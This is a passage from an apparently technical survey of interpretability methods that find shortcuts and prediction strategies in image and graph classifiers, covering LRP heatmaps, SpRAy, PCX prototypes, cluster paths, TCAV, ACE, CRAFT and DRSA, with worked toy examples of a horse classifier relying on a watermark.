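where R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is the contribution of unit i in the previous layer to unit j's total, typically i's activation times the connecting weight. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The relevances in every layer therefore add up to the logit. At the pixels, they form a heatmap.

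The division produces very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the same unit would pass back 180 and −174. A common variant, the ε-rule, limits this by adding a small number to the denominator. Other variants count only positive contributions. Dreyer and colleagues note that in ReLU networks the ε-rule is very similar to multiplying each activation by the slope of the logit. Like that method, it can therefore give zero relevance to a feature that the prediction depends on.

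### The horse watermark

In the best-known use of this approach, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local edge patterns in eight overlapping areas of the image and feeds the summaries to a linear classifier. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

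In the heatmaps, the neural network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag naming their source. Researchers had apparently used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags. LRP works for both kinds of classifier, but this famous shortcut belongs to the one that isn't a neural network.

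The researchers first found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is too slow for a large data set. They then developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance within each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, forming a graph.
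4. Use the graph's eigenvalues to estimate the number of clusters, and assign each heatmap to one.
5. Look at the heatmaps and photographs in each cluster.

The fourth step uses the matrix L = D − W. An entry of W is 1 if two heatmaps are linked and 0 if they aren't, and the diagonal matrix D records how many links each heatmap has. If the graph has four unconnected pieces, exactly four eigenvalues of L are zero. In real data a few links usually connect the pieces, so one looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, called the eigengap.

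The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps had gaps after the third and fourth. The four clusters corresponded to a horse with a rider, the source tag in upright photographs, hurdles and other riding equipment, and the source tag in landscape photographs. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the same analysis to the photographs themselves, or to the neural network's heatmaps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. The four clusters therefore reflect how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs, and sorting the photographs by appearance would not have revealed them.

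The researchers edited images to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

Accuracy on subgroups isn't enough to identify a shortcut. Both classifiers recognised a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. The neural network's highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. The network may have done better on these photographs because horses photographed from the front in mid-jump fill a tall, narrow area, and both classifiers did better on horses in such areas. Painting out the hurdles would test this directly.

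SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had extended each photograph by repeating its border pixels. Photographs of aeroplanes often have plain sky at the edges, and in one cluster of aeroplane heatmaps the relevance lay on the added borders. Filling these borders with random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, while filling them with plain sky blue lowered it much less. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain borders gave a higher aeroplane score than noisy ones.

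An average over the class had concealed this shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also calculated, for each class, the ratio of the average relevance per pixel outside the labelled objects to the average inside them. The ratio was low for aeroplanes, which suggests that the neural network relies mainly on the aeroplane. That may be true of most of the photographs, but the ratio doesn't reveal a smaller group in which the border matters.

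### Prototypical Concept-based Explanations

SpRAy probably split the source tag into two clusters because heatmaps record where the relevance is, and the tag covers different cells of the grid in upright and landscape photographs. Dreyer and colleagues avoid this dependence on position in their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), by using the channels of a hidden layer. They treat each channel as a concept and add up its relevance over all positions in the image. They then divide by the sum of the absolute values, so that each number is a share of the total. This gives one concept relevance vector per prediction.

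For each class, they fit a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of its training images. This describes the vectors as a combination of *m* bell-shaped clouds:

p(ν) = λ₁ N(ν; μ₁, C₁) + … + λ_m N(ν; μ_m, C_m),

where ν is a concept relevance vector, μ_i is the centre of a cloud, C_i is its covariance matrix, and λ_i is its share of the class. The covariance matrix describes how much each concept's relevance varies and which concepts tend to rise and fall together. The centres are the prototypes.

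A new prediction goes to the cloud with the highest density at its vector, among all the clouds of all classes. This rule leaves out λ, so a cloud that represents few training images competes on equal terms with a common one. The density of the whole mixture shows how ordinary the prediction is for its class, and the difference vector

Δ = ν − μ_i

shows which concepts make it unusual. Suppose a flamingo prototype has relevances of 0.40 for "feather", 0.35 for "red colour" and 0.10 for "water", and a new prediction has 0.38, 0.10 and 0.35. The differences are −0.02, −0.25 and 0.25, so the network used feathers about as much as usual, redness less and water more. The same difference lowers the density more if that concept's relevance hardly varies within the cloud.

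Estimating the clouds requires a lot of data. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, one of the networks in the study, has 512 channels, so a full covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. An ImageNet class has roughly 1,300 training photographs, or about 160 per cloud if there are eight clouds. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when there are few data points.

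To compare relevance with activation on groups with known correct answers, they took eight related ImageNet classes at a time, such as eight kinds of cat, and fitted one prototype to each. They then measured coverage, which is how often new images were assigned to the right prototype. Guessing would give 12.5%. The table shows their results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order, averaged over several layers. Higher is better in every column.

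| Vectors | Coverage (%) | Stability | Sparseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, LRP with ε-rule | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 |
| Relevance, activation × slope | 56.2 / 66.3 / 50.8 | 91.8 / 90.7 / 84.1 | 37.1 / 36.6 / 35.5 | 12.2 / 14.2 / 6.7 |
| Mean activation | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |

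Stability measures how similar the prototypes are when the researchers fit them to different parts of the data. Sparseness measures how strongly each prototype concentrates on a few concepts. To test faithfulness, the researchers set the most relevant concepts of the nearest prototype to zero, one after another, and measured how much the logit fell.

Relevance has a large advantage in coverage but a small one in faithfulness. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the prototypes based on activations were more stable. The attribution method also affects coverage. In EfficientNet-B0, coverage was about 20 points higher with the ε-rule than with activation times slope.

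The coverage results may also overstate how well relevance separates strategies within a class, because the eight groups in this test are different classes. Relevance starts from the logit of a particular class, so it starts from different output weights for different classes, which helps to tell their predictions apart. For two strategies for recognising a horse, relevance starts from the same logit, so the output weights don't help to separate them.

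### What the prototypes revealed

For the ImageNet class "carton", the concept most characteristic of the prototype was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image. Dreyer and colleagues also found a cluster of training images, far from the prototype, that showed cats sitting in cartons. In these images, concepts for cat features were highly relevant to "carton", and the network gave "carton" a high probability. When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, the cat images got their own prototype.

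The watermark finding shows that a shortcut can be part of typical predictions as well as unusual ones. Someone who inspected only the outliers would have found the cats but might have missed the watermark.

Other prototypes revealed errors in the data. The class "tiger cat" contained tigers, and "lacewing", a kind of insect, contained butterflies called Leopard Lacewings. In "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, one prototype represented photographs of soldiers whose heads had been cropped out, probably during data augmentation. Channels for uniforms had high relevance in this prototype, and a channel for the helmet's domed shape had almost none. This is unusually good evidence for a second route to the prediction, because the helmet isn't in the photographs and the network must use something else to label them correctly.

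The researchers also used PCX to detect images from outside the training domain, such as photographs of rooms given to a bird classifier. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a familiar image gets a more ordinary score than an unfamiliar one (random guessing gives 50%). For networks trained on bird species, PCX averaged 98.0%, a baseline that uses the highest class probability averaged 92.0%, and Energy, which combines all the logits into one score, averaged 87.4%. Energy did better than PCX for networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes (89.5% against 87.2%), and on ImageNet (99.6% against 99.1%).

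These experiments used only one prototype per class, so they don't test whether dividing a class's predictions into several strategies helps. They do show that a shortcut can make an unfamiliar image look ordinary, so a prediction can be typical of the network without being well founded. For example, a blurry photograph of a scene resembled the prototype for "Windsor tie" because many training photographs of ties have low resolution, and a "blur" concept was highly relevant in both the photograph and the prototype.

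### Paths through several layers

PCX describes a prediction at one layer. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) describe it across several layers, building on an earlier method called PathFinder. They record the activations of the training images at selected layers and use k-means to divide each layer's activations into clusters. An image's cluster path is the sequence of clusters its activations fall into. If they are nearest to the centre of cluster 2 in the first selected layer, cluster 5 in the second and cluster 1 in the third, the image's path is 2→5→1. They hypothesise that the network processes images with the same path through the same intermediate concepts.

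The researchers tested this on a small convolutional network with a deliberate shortcut. They added a coloured patch to each cat and dog picture from CIFAR-10, using red for cats and blue for dogs in 90% of cases. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on test images with the same pattern. When they chose the patch colours at random, accuracy fell to 54%, so the network had learned little about the animals themselves.

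They then divided the activations of four layers into 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters, which allows 24 paths. Of 10,000 images, 9,997 followed one of three:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | blue in all but 2 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | almost always red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | a mixture of other colours |

At least 50 of the 52 cats on the first path had a blue patch, so they followed the path of the dogs with blue patches rather than that of the other cats. The images on the third path had neither of the two useful colours. The network performs close to chance when colours are random, so it was probably mostly guessing on these images. A cluster can therefore also consist of images that lack the usual cue.

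Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the paths as statistical correlations rather than causal evidence. In this experiment, the causal evidence comes from randomising the colours.

Their study of a network that classifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities lacks such evidence. Two paths for blond hair, 4→0→0→2 and 3→0→0→2, differ only in the first selected layer. Images on the first path have warm, earthy backgrounds, while images on the second have stark black or white ones. The first group includes several people with brown hair whom the network had labelled blond, so the background may well affect the label. But because the method clusters activations, the paths would also separate if the network detected the background but didn't use it to classify hair colour.

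### Exemplars and rules for graphs

The same approach works on data other than images. A graph neural network can classify each node of a graph, such as a paper in a citation network, by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. Armgaan and colleagues take the nodes that the network assigns to a class and group them by their embeddings, which are activations rather than relevances.

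In GnnXemplar, one node represents another if it is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in the same predicted class. The program first picks the node that represents the most others, then repeatedly adds the node that represents the most nodes not yet covered, until it has a set number of exemplars. This procedure guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

A language model then writes a short program for each exemplar. The program takes a summary of a node and its neighbourhood and should return "true" for the nodes that the exemplar represents and "false" for the others. The language model revises the program several times, using the cases the program got wrong, and then translates it into plain English. On eight data sets, the combined rules agreed with the network on 78% to 93% of test nodes. Three earlier methods never exceeded 56% on any of these data sets and often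 produced no usable rule.

In a data set called Questions, inactive users are mostly connected to active ones, but the rule for "inactive" described users whose neighbours are also inactive. Armgaan and colleagues checked the network's predictions and found that it had labelled the neighbours inactive too, so the rule had correctly reflected the network's mistake rather than the real pattern.

However, the language model writes its rules from summaries that include the labels the network predicts for a node's neighbours, which the network doesn't receive as input. Neighbouring nodes share much of the information that the network receives, so their predicted labels will often be the same. A rule about neighbours' labels can therefore be accurate without naming anything that the network used. Armgaan and colleagues say that their method can't provide a detailed understanding of the mechanism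 as long as it has access only to the embeddings.

### How many strategies?

All of these methods require a value for the number of groups. SpRAy estimates it from the eigengap, which works only if the groups are well separated. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with four artificial groups whose centres are 2 apart. The eigenvalues clearly indicated four groups when the standard deviation of each group was 0.2 or 0.4. At 0.8, the groups overlapped and the gap disappeared.

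In PCX, the researcher chooses the number. With a single prototype, the class "fireboat" appeared as boats spraying water. With four, there were boats with fountains of different strengths and boats with none. As Dreyer and colleagues added prototypes, they observed several trends:

- Stability fell, since each prototype depends on fewer images and changes more when the sample changes.
- Sparseness rised as each prototype covered a narrower range of predictions and concentrated on fewer concepts.
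- Coverage rose, as did the ability to detect outliers.
- Faithfulness didn't change significantly when the researchers removed all concepts in turn, but it improved when they removed only the top 10%.

The last result is the most relevant to mechanisms because it involves ablation. With more prototypes, the nearest one better identified the few concepts that mattered most for an image. For less important concepts, prototypes that summarised more of the class did better. This suggests that the extra prototypes capture real differences in what the network relies on, but mainly in their top few concepts.

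Kroeger and Bindschaedler add clusters until a separate classifier, trained to predict the network's label from the path alone, stops improving. For hair colour, this classifier matched the network on 81% of images with 5 clusters in the last layer, 88% with 10 and about 90% with 15. Adding clusters also increases the number of possible paths. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, four layers with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters allowed 800,000 paths. Only 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images.

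None of these criteria measures the number of mechanisms. Two mechanisms that lead to the same label can be merged without making the label any harder to predict, so the method of Kroeger and Bindschaedler gives no reason to separate them. The eigengap depends on how clearly the heatmaps separate, which depends on how the researcher shrinks and compares them. A rare mechanism may not get its own group under any of the criteria. It therefore makes sense to try several numbers of groups, see which groups persist, and look at images far from every centre, where the cats in cartons first appeared.

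### From a cluster to a mechanism

A cluster is best treated as a hypothesis about a shared mechanism, because its predictions have similar relevances or activations, but different parts of the network may have produced them.

One mechanism can produce two clusters. This may have happened with the source tag, if the Fisher vector classifier handles it the same way in upright and landscape photographs. Small changes to an image can also move it to a different cluster. Kroeger and Bindschaedler rotated, shifted and rescaled photographs slightly and checked whether each stayed in the same cluster at every layer. With the largest changes, only 77% of the cluster assignments stayed the same, while accuracy fell from 100% on the unchanged photographs to 90%. In some of the cases where the cluster changed, the network may have used a different mechanism, but in others the activations may only have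 crossed a boundary between k-means clusters.

Two mechanisms can also share a cluster. Suppose the "max" horse classifier passes shape and watermark to another unit, m = max(*s*, *w*), and computes the logit as 4m − 2. In all 100 horse photographs, m is 1 and has a relevance of 4. Clustering at that layer therefore puts them all in one group, while clustering one layer earlier separates shape-only from watermark-only photographs. Adding up relevance within a channel can also hide the difference between mechanisms. One channel that mattered for "carton" responds to thin lines such as spider webs, and Dreyer and colleagues suspect that both the writing on boxes and the watermark activate it. Cartons with writing and cartons with a watermark could then have nearly the same vector.

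Ablation can show whether two clusters have separate mechanisms. One can switch off the parts of the network with the highest relevance in the first cluster and check the labels in both clusters, then repeat this for the second cluster. If each ablation removes the label only in its own cluster, the mechanisms are separate. If either ablation removes it in both, the mechanisms share at least one necessary part.

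The same idea works within a single cluster. If all the images depend on the same mechanism, they should respond the same way when one possible cue is removed. Of the 100 photographs that share a relevance of 4 at m, only the 20 with just a watermark lose their label when *w* is off, so the cluster is mixed. Testing the photographs with both cues still requires switching off both units.

Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that the classifier depended on the source tag by editing the tag out of images, but this doesn't show whether the two tag clusters share a mechanism. Ablating part of the network could test that. The Fisher vector classifier has a separate summary for each of its eight image areas, so one could switch off the summaries that matter most for tagged upright photographs and check whether the classifier also stops recognising tagged landscape ones. Horse photographs without a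 tag would serve as a control, because those summaries also contain other information.

Editing the images would be a good start for the cats in cartons. If the "carton" logit falls when the cat is painted out, the cat contributes to the prediction. Painting out the carton and leaving the cat would test whether the cat provides a separate route to the prediction. If the network still predicts "carton", the cat is sufficient in that scene. If it doesn't, the cat adds to the evidence from the carton but can't replace it.

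## Concept scores aggregated over a class

Concept scores start from features that already have names, so nobody has to look at each cluster of predictions and work out what its photographs have in common. A researcher takes a feature such as "striped", finds a direction in a hidden layer that corresponds to it, and calculates one number for how strongly the class depends on that direction. The list of scores is much shorter than a set of clusters because each score combines all the predictions that clustering separates.

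### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things (in some experiments 30 from a search engine were enough) and a set of random pictures.
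2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one hidden layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the concept activation vector **v** is the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped pictures.
4. For each zebra photograph x, compute S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · **v**, where f(x) is the list of activations and h is the part of the network that turns them into the zebra logit. S(x) is the slope of the logit along the concept direction.
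5. Count the photographs for which the slope is positive:

TCAV = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|,

where X is the set of all inputs labelled "zebra". A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the logit for 90% of them.

A set of random pictures would also produce a direction, and therefore a score. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In two widely used classifiers, the concepts that passed this test included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

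The formula counts only the sign of each slope. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the slopes themselves over the images that the network assigns to the class. The choice of images matters when the network relies on shortcuts. A cow that the network labels "horse" because of a watermark would count in this variant, but not in a score calculated over photographs of actual horses.

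### Scores for the horse classifier

In the horse classifier, the concept directions are the axes for the shape unit *s* and the watermark unit *w*. The table gives the TCAV scores over the 100 photographs for the two earlier versions of the classifier and for a third that requires both features. Of the photographs, 70 have only the shape, 20 have only the watermark, and 10 have both.

| Network | Horse logit | Shape | Watermark |
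|---|---|---|---|
| "Sum" | 4(*s* + *w*) − 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Max" | 4 · max(*s*, *w*) − 2 | 0.7 (0.8 with ties) | 0.2 (0.3 with ties) |
| "Both" | 4(*s* + *w*) − 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the "sum" network, the logit rises by 4 along either axis from any starting point, so both concepts get the highest possible score. They would get it even if only one photograph in a thousand had a watermark. In the "max" network, only the larger input has an effect, so each concept's score comes from the photographs where it appears alone. The inputs tie only in the 10 photographs with both concepts, where the slope is undefined.

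The "sum" and "both" networks have identical scores, although either feature alone is enough for the label in the "sum" network and the "both" network requires both. The "both" network would recognise only 10 of the 100 horses. TCAV can't detect this difference because subtracting a constant from the logit doesn't change any slope. A class score therefore doesn't show which concepts occur together, which are alternatives, or how many inputs depend on each.

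The significance test can even miss both routes. If half the photographs had only the shape and half only the watermark, each concept would score 0.5 in the "max" network, which is the value for no effect in the test.

These calculations also assume that the learned directions are exact. Suppose the watermark examples are mostly horse photographs and the random pictures aren't. The linear classifier can then separate the sets partly by the horse's shape, and the watermark direction might come out as (0.1, 0.995) instead of (0, 1). In the "max" network, the slope along this direction on a shape-only photograph is 0.4. Because this is positive, though small, the watermark's score rises from 0.2 to 1.0. The average slope over the 90 photographs without ties would rise only from 0.9 to 1.2.

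*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a general problem, in which a concept's score absorbs the contribution of correlated concepts. It adds that small changes to the concept examples or the audit images can shift the scores substantially. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that the same concept can also get inconsistent scores in different layers, as it does for ImageNet classes including "car wheel", "dock" and "lionfish".

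Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, propose replacing the single score with separate tests of whether a concept is necessary for a class and whether it is sufficient. If "lab coat" has a high score for "doctor", one still doesn't know whether everybody the network calls a doctor wears a lab coat, or whether it calls everybody in a lab coat a doctor. To test a concept, they copy the upper part of the network and retrain the copy to detect that concept. For combinations, such as a diagnosis that requires either symptoms A and B or symptoms C and D, they build a decision tree of concepts.

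This would distinguish the "both" network, where the shape is necessary but not sufficient, from the "sum" network, where it is sufficient but not necessary. It couldn't distinguish "sum" from "max", because they give every image the same label. A concept can also look necessary just because it is always present, as grass might be in horse photographs.

### Extracting the concepts automatically

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, a method that generates candidate concepts from images of the class. ACE cuts 50 images into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, to capture objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, records its activations and groups the segments by activation with k-means. It then treats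 each cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

In a network trained on ImageNet, the highest-scoring concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48. They also tested the network on 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. It kept roughly 80% of its original accuracy when shown only the top five concepts, and when those concepts were removed, it misclassified over 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. This is good evidence that the five concepts matter as a group, but it doesn't show whether the ball could make up for a missing jersey.

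For some classes, the arrangement of the concepts hardly affects the network's prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted examples of a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still classified more than 80% of these images correctly.

ACE discards segments that are unlike the rest of their cluster, including those from concepts that appear in only a few images. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of grass in a single photograph of a police van. The rule removes a lot of clutter, but it would also remove a rare shortcut. A watermark on 2% of a class's photographs would appear, on average, in one of the 50 images.

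K-means assigns each segment to one concept, although a segment can show several things. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead. They take the images that the network assigns to the class, cut crops from them and stack the crops' activations as the rows of a matrix **A**. They then look for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

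**A** ≈ **U** **W**ᵀ.

Each column of **W** is a concept direction, and each row of **U** gives the amount of each concept in one crop. A crop from a photograph of someone cutting wood might score 0.8 for "saw blade" and 0.5 for "jeans". No entry in either matrix is negative, so concepts can only add to one another. For the class "chain saw", the method found concepts for the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

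Layers near the output can merge features that earlier layers keep separate. When a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and repeats the factorisation on them in an earlier layer, which splits the concept into narrower ones. In a study, participants saw a crop with both its original concept and a narrower one, and chose the narrower one as the better fit about three times out of four.

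Several members of the same team later compared the ways of extracting concepts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat them all as the same factorisation under different constraints. These are the results for ResNet-50, averaged over 10 ImageNet classes:

| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Instability across samples (lower is better) |
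|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | one concept per item | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| PCA | directions at right angles | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| NMF (CRAFT) | no negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.14 |

PCA reconstructs the activations best, but its concepts change most when the images change. It can also miss a feature that is present in every image of the class, such as a dog's head, because the feature doesn't contribute to the variation between them. Fel and Boutin's team prefer NMF as a compromise.

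### How an average hides an interaction

A concept that helps to reconstruct the activations may still be irrelevant to the logit, so CRAFT estimates importance separately. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, passes the altered activations through the rest of the network, and records how the output Y varies. The total Sobol index of concept *i* is

S_i = E[ Var(Y | all multipliers except *i*) ] / Var(Y).

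The numerator is the variation that remains, on average, when every concept except *i* is fixed, so the index includes the concept's own effect and its interactions with other concepts. Removing concepts in order of this index lowered the class logit faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores.

The total Sobol index can distinguish the "sum" and "max" horse classifiers, but only on the photographs with both features:

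| Photographs | "Sum": shape / watermark | "Max": shape / watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only (70) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Watermark only (20) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Both (10) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| Average over all 100 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.76 / 0.26 |

When effects add up, the indices sum to 1. In the "max" network they sum to 1.2 for a photograph with both features, because the effect of each depends on the other. Averaging over the class reduces this difference to 0.01 per concept, which would be easy to mistake for sampling error. The averages also can't show that the shape and the watermark usually appear in different photographs. If every photograph had indices of 0.75 and 0.25, the class would get the same scores as in the "sum" network.

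The scores for individual images can be used to tell these cases apart. One approach uses them when choosing the directions, and another uses them when displaying the results.

### Directions chosen for their relevance

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, look for concepts that account for relevance instead of activation. Let **a** be the activations of a layer, and let **c** be a list with one entry per unit, equal to the unit's relevance divided by its activation (or zero if the unit is inactive). If the columns of a matrix U are directions at right angles to one another, the relevance of the subspace they span is

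R = (Uᵀ**a**)ᵀ(Uᵀ**c**).

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace of a chosen size with the highest average R over the class. This problem has an exact solution, in which the columns of U are the eigenvectors of E[**a** **c**ᵀ + **c** **a**ᵀ] with the largest eigenvalues. Ordinary PCA would use the activations in place of **c**, so a feature that varies a lot could dominate the result even if it had no effect on the logit.

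To test PRCA, Chormai and colleagues removed patches from images in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the network's output, where lower is better. For VGG-16 with LRP, the explanation from a single PRCA direction scored 5.36, compared with 7.92 for a PCA direction and 5.97 for the whole layer. They suggest that one direction can do better than the whole layer because it leaves out negative evidence that hides weaker features in the full heatmap.

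PRCA is still an average, and it doesn't separate routes. Suppose one horse photograph has only the shape and another has only the watermark. Every direction between the two axes has the same average relevance, 2, so PRCA won't necessarily return the axes themselves.

Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) changes the objective to solve this problem. It divides the layer into K subspaces and maximises

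( (1/K) Σ_k √Q_k )², where Q_k = √( (1/N) Σ_n (R⁺_kn)² ).

R⁺_kn is the relevance of subspace k for image n, with negative values set to zero, and N is the number of images. Squaring the relevances favors subspaces that are very relevant to some images over subspaces that are slightly relevant to all. Taking the square root of each Q_k discourages solutions in which one subspace has nearly all the relevance.

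For the same two photographs, the shape and watermark axes have relevances of 4 and 0 in one and 0 and 4 in the other, which gives an objective of √8, or about 2.8. Two diagonal directions would each have a relevance of 2 in both photographs, which gives an objective of 2. DRSA's objective is therefore higher for the directions that separate the routes. The optimisation has no exact solution, so the program starts from random directions and improves them step by step.

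For "basketball", DRSA with four subspaces separated the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. Chormai and colleagues tested whether the four heatmaps lead to the important parts of an image faster than a single heatmap. In VGG-16, DRSA scored 2.81 (lower is better), the same method with activations in place of **c** scored 3.20, and random subspaces 4.07. In NFNet-F0, a more recent network, using relevance instead of activations made no difference, and both versions scored 1.96. Heatmaps score better on this test when they highlight different places, so it wouldn't detect a successful separation of an object's shape from its colour.

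DRSA also isolated the Chinese watermark in "carton" images that PCX had found. One of its four subspaces distinguished watermarked cartons from others with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best SpRAy cluster. When Chormai and colleagues added artificial versions of the watermark to a quarter of the images from similar classes, such as "crate" and "envelope", the network's accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the "carton" logit recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer recovered 4.8 points but required training images with artificial watermarks.

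Relevance for each image can also show which concepts occur together. In an analysis of six butterfly classes with eight subspaces, monarchs had high relevance in the subspaces for white dots and for orange and black wing texture. Admirals also had white dots, but with a different orange pattern. DRSA can't establish whether a monarch with only one of these two features would keep its label.

### The strategic cluster graph

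In their 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues keep the concepts from NMF but change how they summarise the importance scores. They compute each concept's importance for every image, then use UMAP, a relative of t-SNE, to place images with similar scores close together on a plane. Each point's colour indicates the image's most important concept. This plot, which they call a strategic cluster graph, is broadly similar to PCX but uses concepts extracted for one class instead of the network's channels.

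Each concept in the graph has two scores. Prevalence is the share of images in which the concept is the most important one, and reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images, while "pile of round, yellow objects" had a reliability of only 40%. The graph also helped explain mistakes, such as an orange classified as a lemon because of its peel and a cathedral roof classified as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

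Prevalence corrects the most misleading result in the horse example. TCAV gives both the shape and the watermark a score of 1.0 in the "sum" network, but the shape is the most important concept in 70 photographs and the watermark in 20, with 10 ties. However, the colour shows only the most important concept, so one has to look at the full list of importances to see that a photograph contains both. Low reliability is also ambiguous. Piles of lemons may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as their resemblance to piles of oranges, so the 40% doesn't prove that the concept is weak evidence.

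Fel and colleagues recommend extracting concepts from the last hidden layer, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations. They prove that four common attribution methods rank the concepts at this layer in the best possible order for removing or adding them one at a time. This guarantee requires the concepts' effects to add up, so any "max" operation has to happen in an earlier layer. Shape and watermark may then reach the last layer as a single concept, whose score would be accurate but would not separate the two.

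### Recent scores based on sparse autoencoders

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. The dictionary covers many classes, and researchers then work out which entries belong to each class.

*ConceptScope* (2025), a method for finding biases in data sets, trains such an autoencoder on the activations of an image model such as CLIP. It computes an activation for every concept in every patch of an image and averages over the patches. Small features can therefore get low scores even when they activate strongly. A concept with an activation of 10 in 2 of 200 patches and 0 in the rest gets the same score, 0.1, as one with an activation of 0.1 everywhere. The scores also describe what CLIP detects in the photographs, which another classifier may not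 use.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) selects the one or five dictionary entries that best distinguish each class from all others in 50 training images, then measures how well they identify the class in new images. Its classes include 1,000 objects, 397 kinds of scene and 47 textures. This tests whether an entry carries information about the class, not whether a classifier's logit depends on it. With a single entry per class, a second mechanism for predicting the class can appear only as missed images. For example, if an entry for a horse's shape identified 80 of 100 horse images, the result would not show that the other 20 have a watermark.

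Ablation results suggest that individual entries often matter little. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features of an aircraft classifier, one at a time. The logit of the correct class fell by 0.098 on average, compared with almost nothing for random features, and the predicted class never changed. The paper concludes that the evidence is spread over many features and locations. The drops could also be small because another feature takes over when one is suppressed, as in the "max" network. Only suppressing the features together would reveal this.

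Another response is to summarise less. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) argues that global summaries often miss shortcuts that occur in only a few images. It divides each image into meaningful segments, such as a dog's ears, and records the relevance of each as a separate entry in a table. The table can therefore reveal watermarks on horse photographs even when they are rare and appear in different places.

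### What the choice of concepts leaves open

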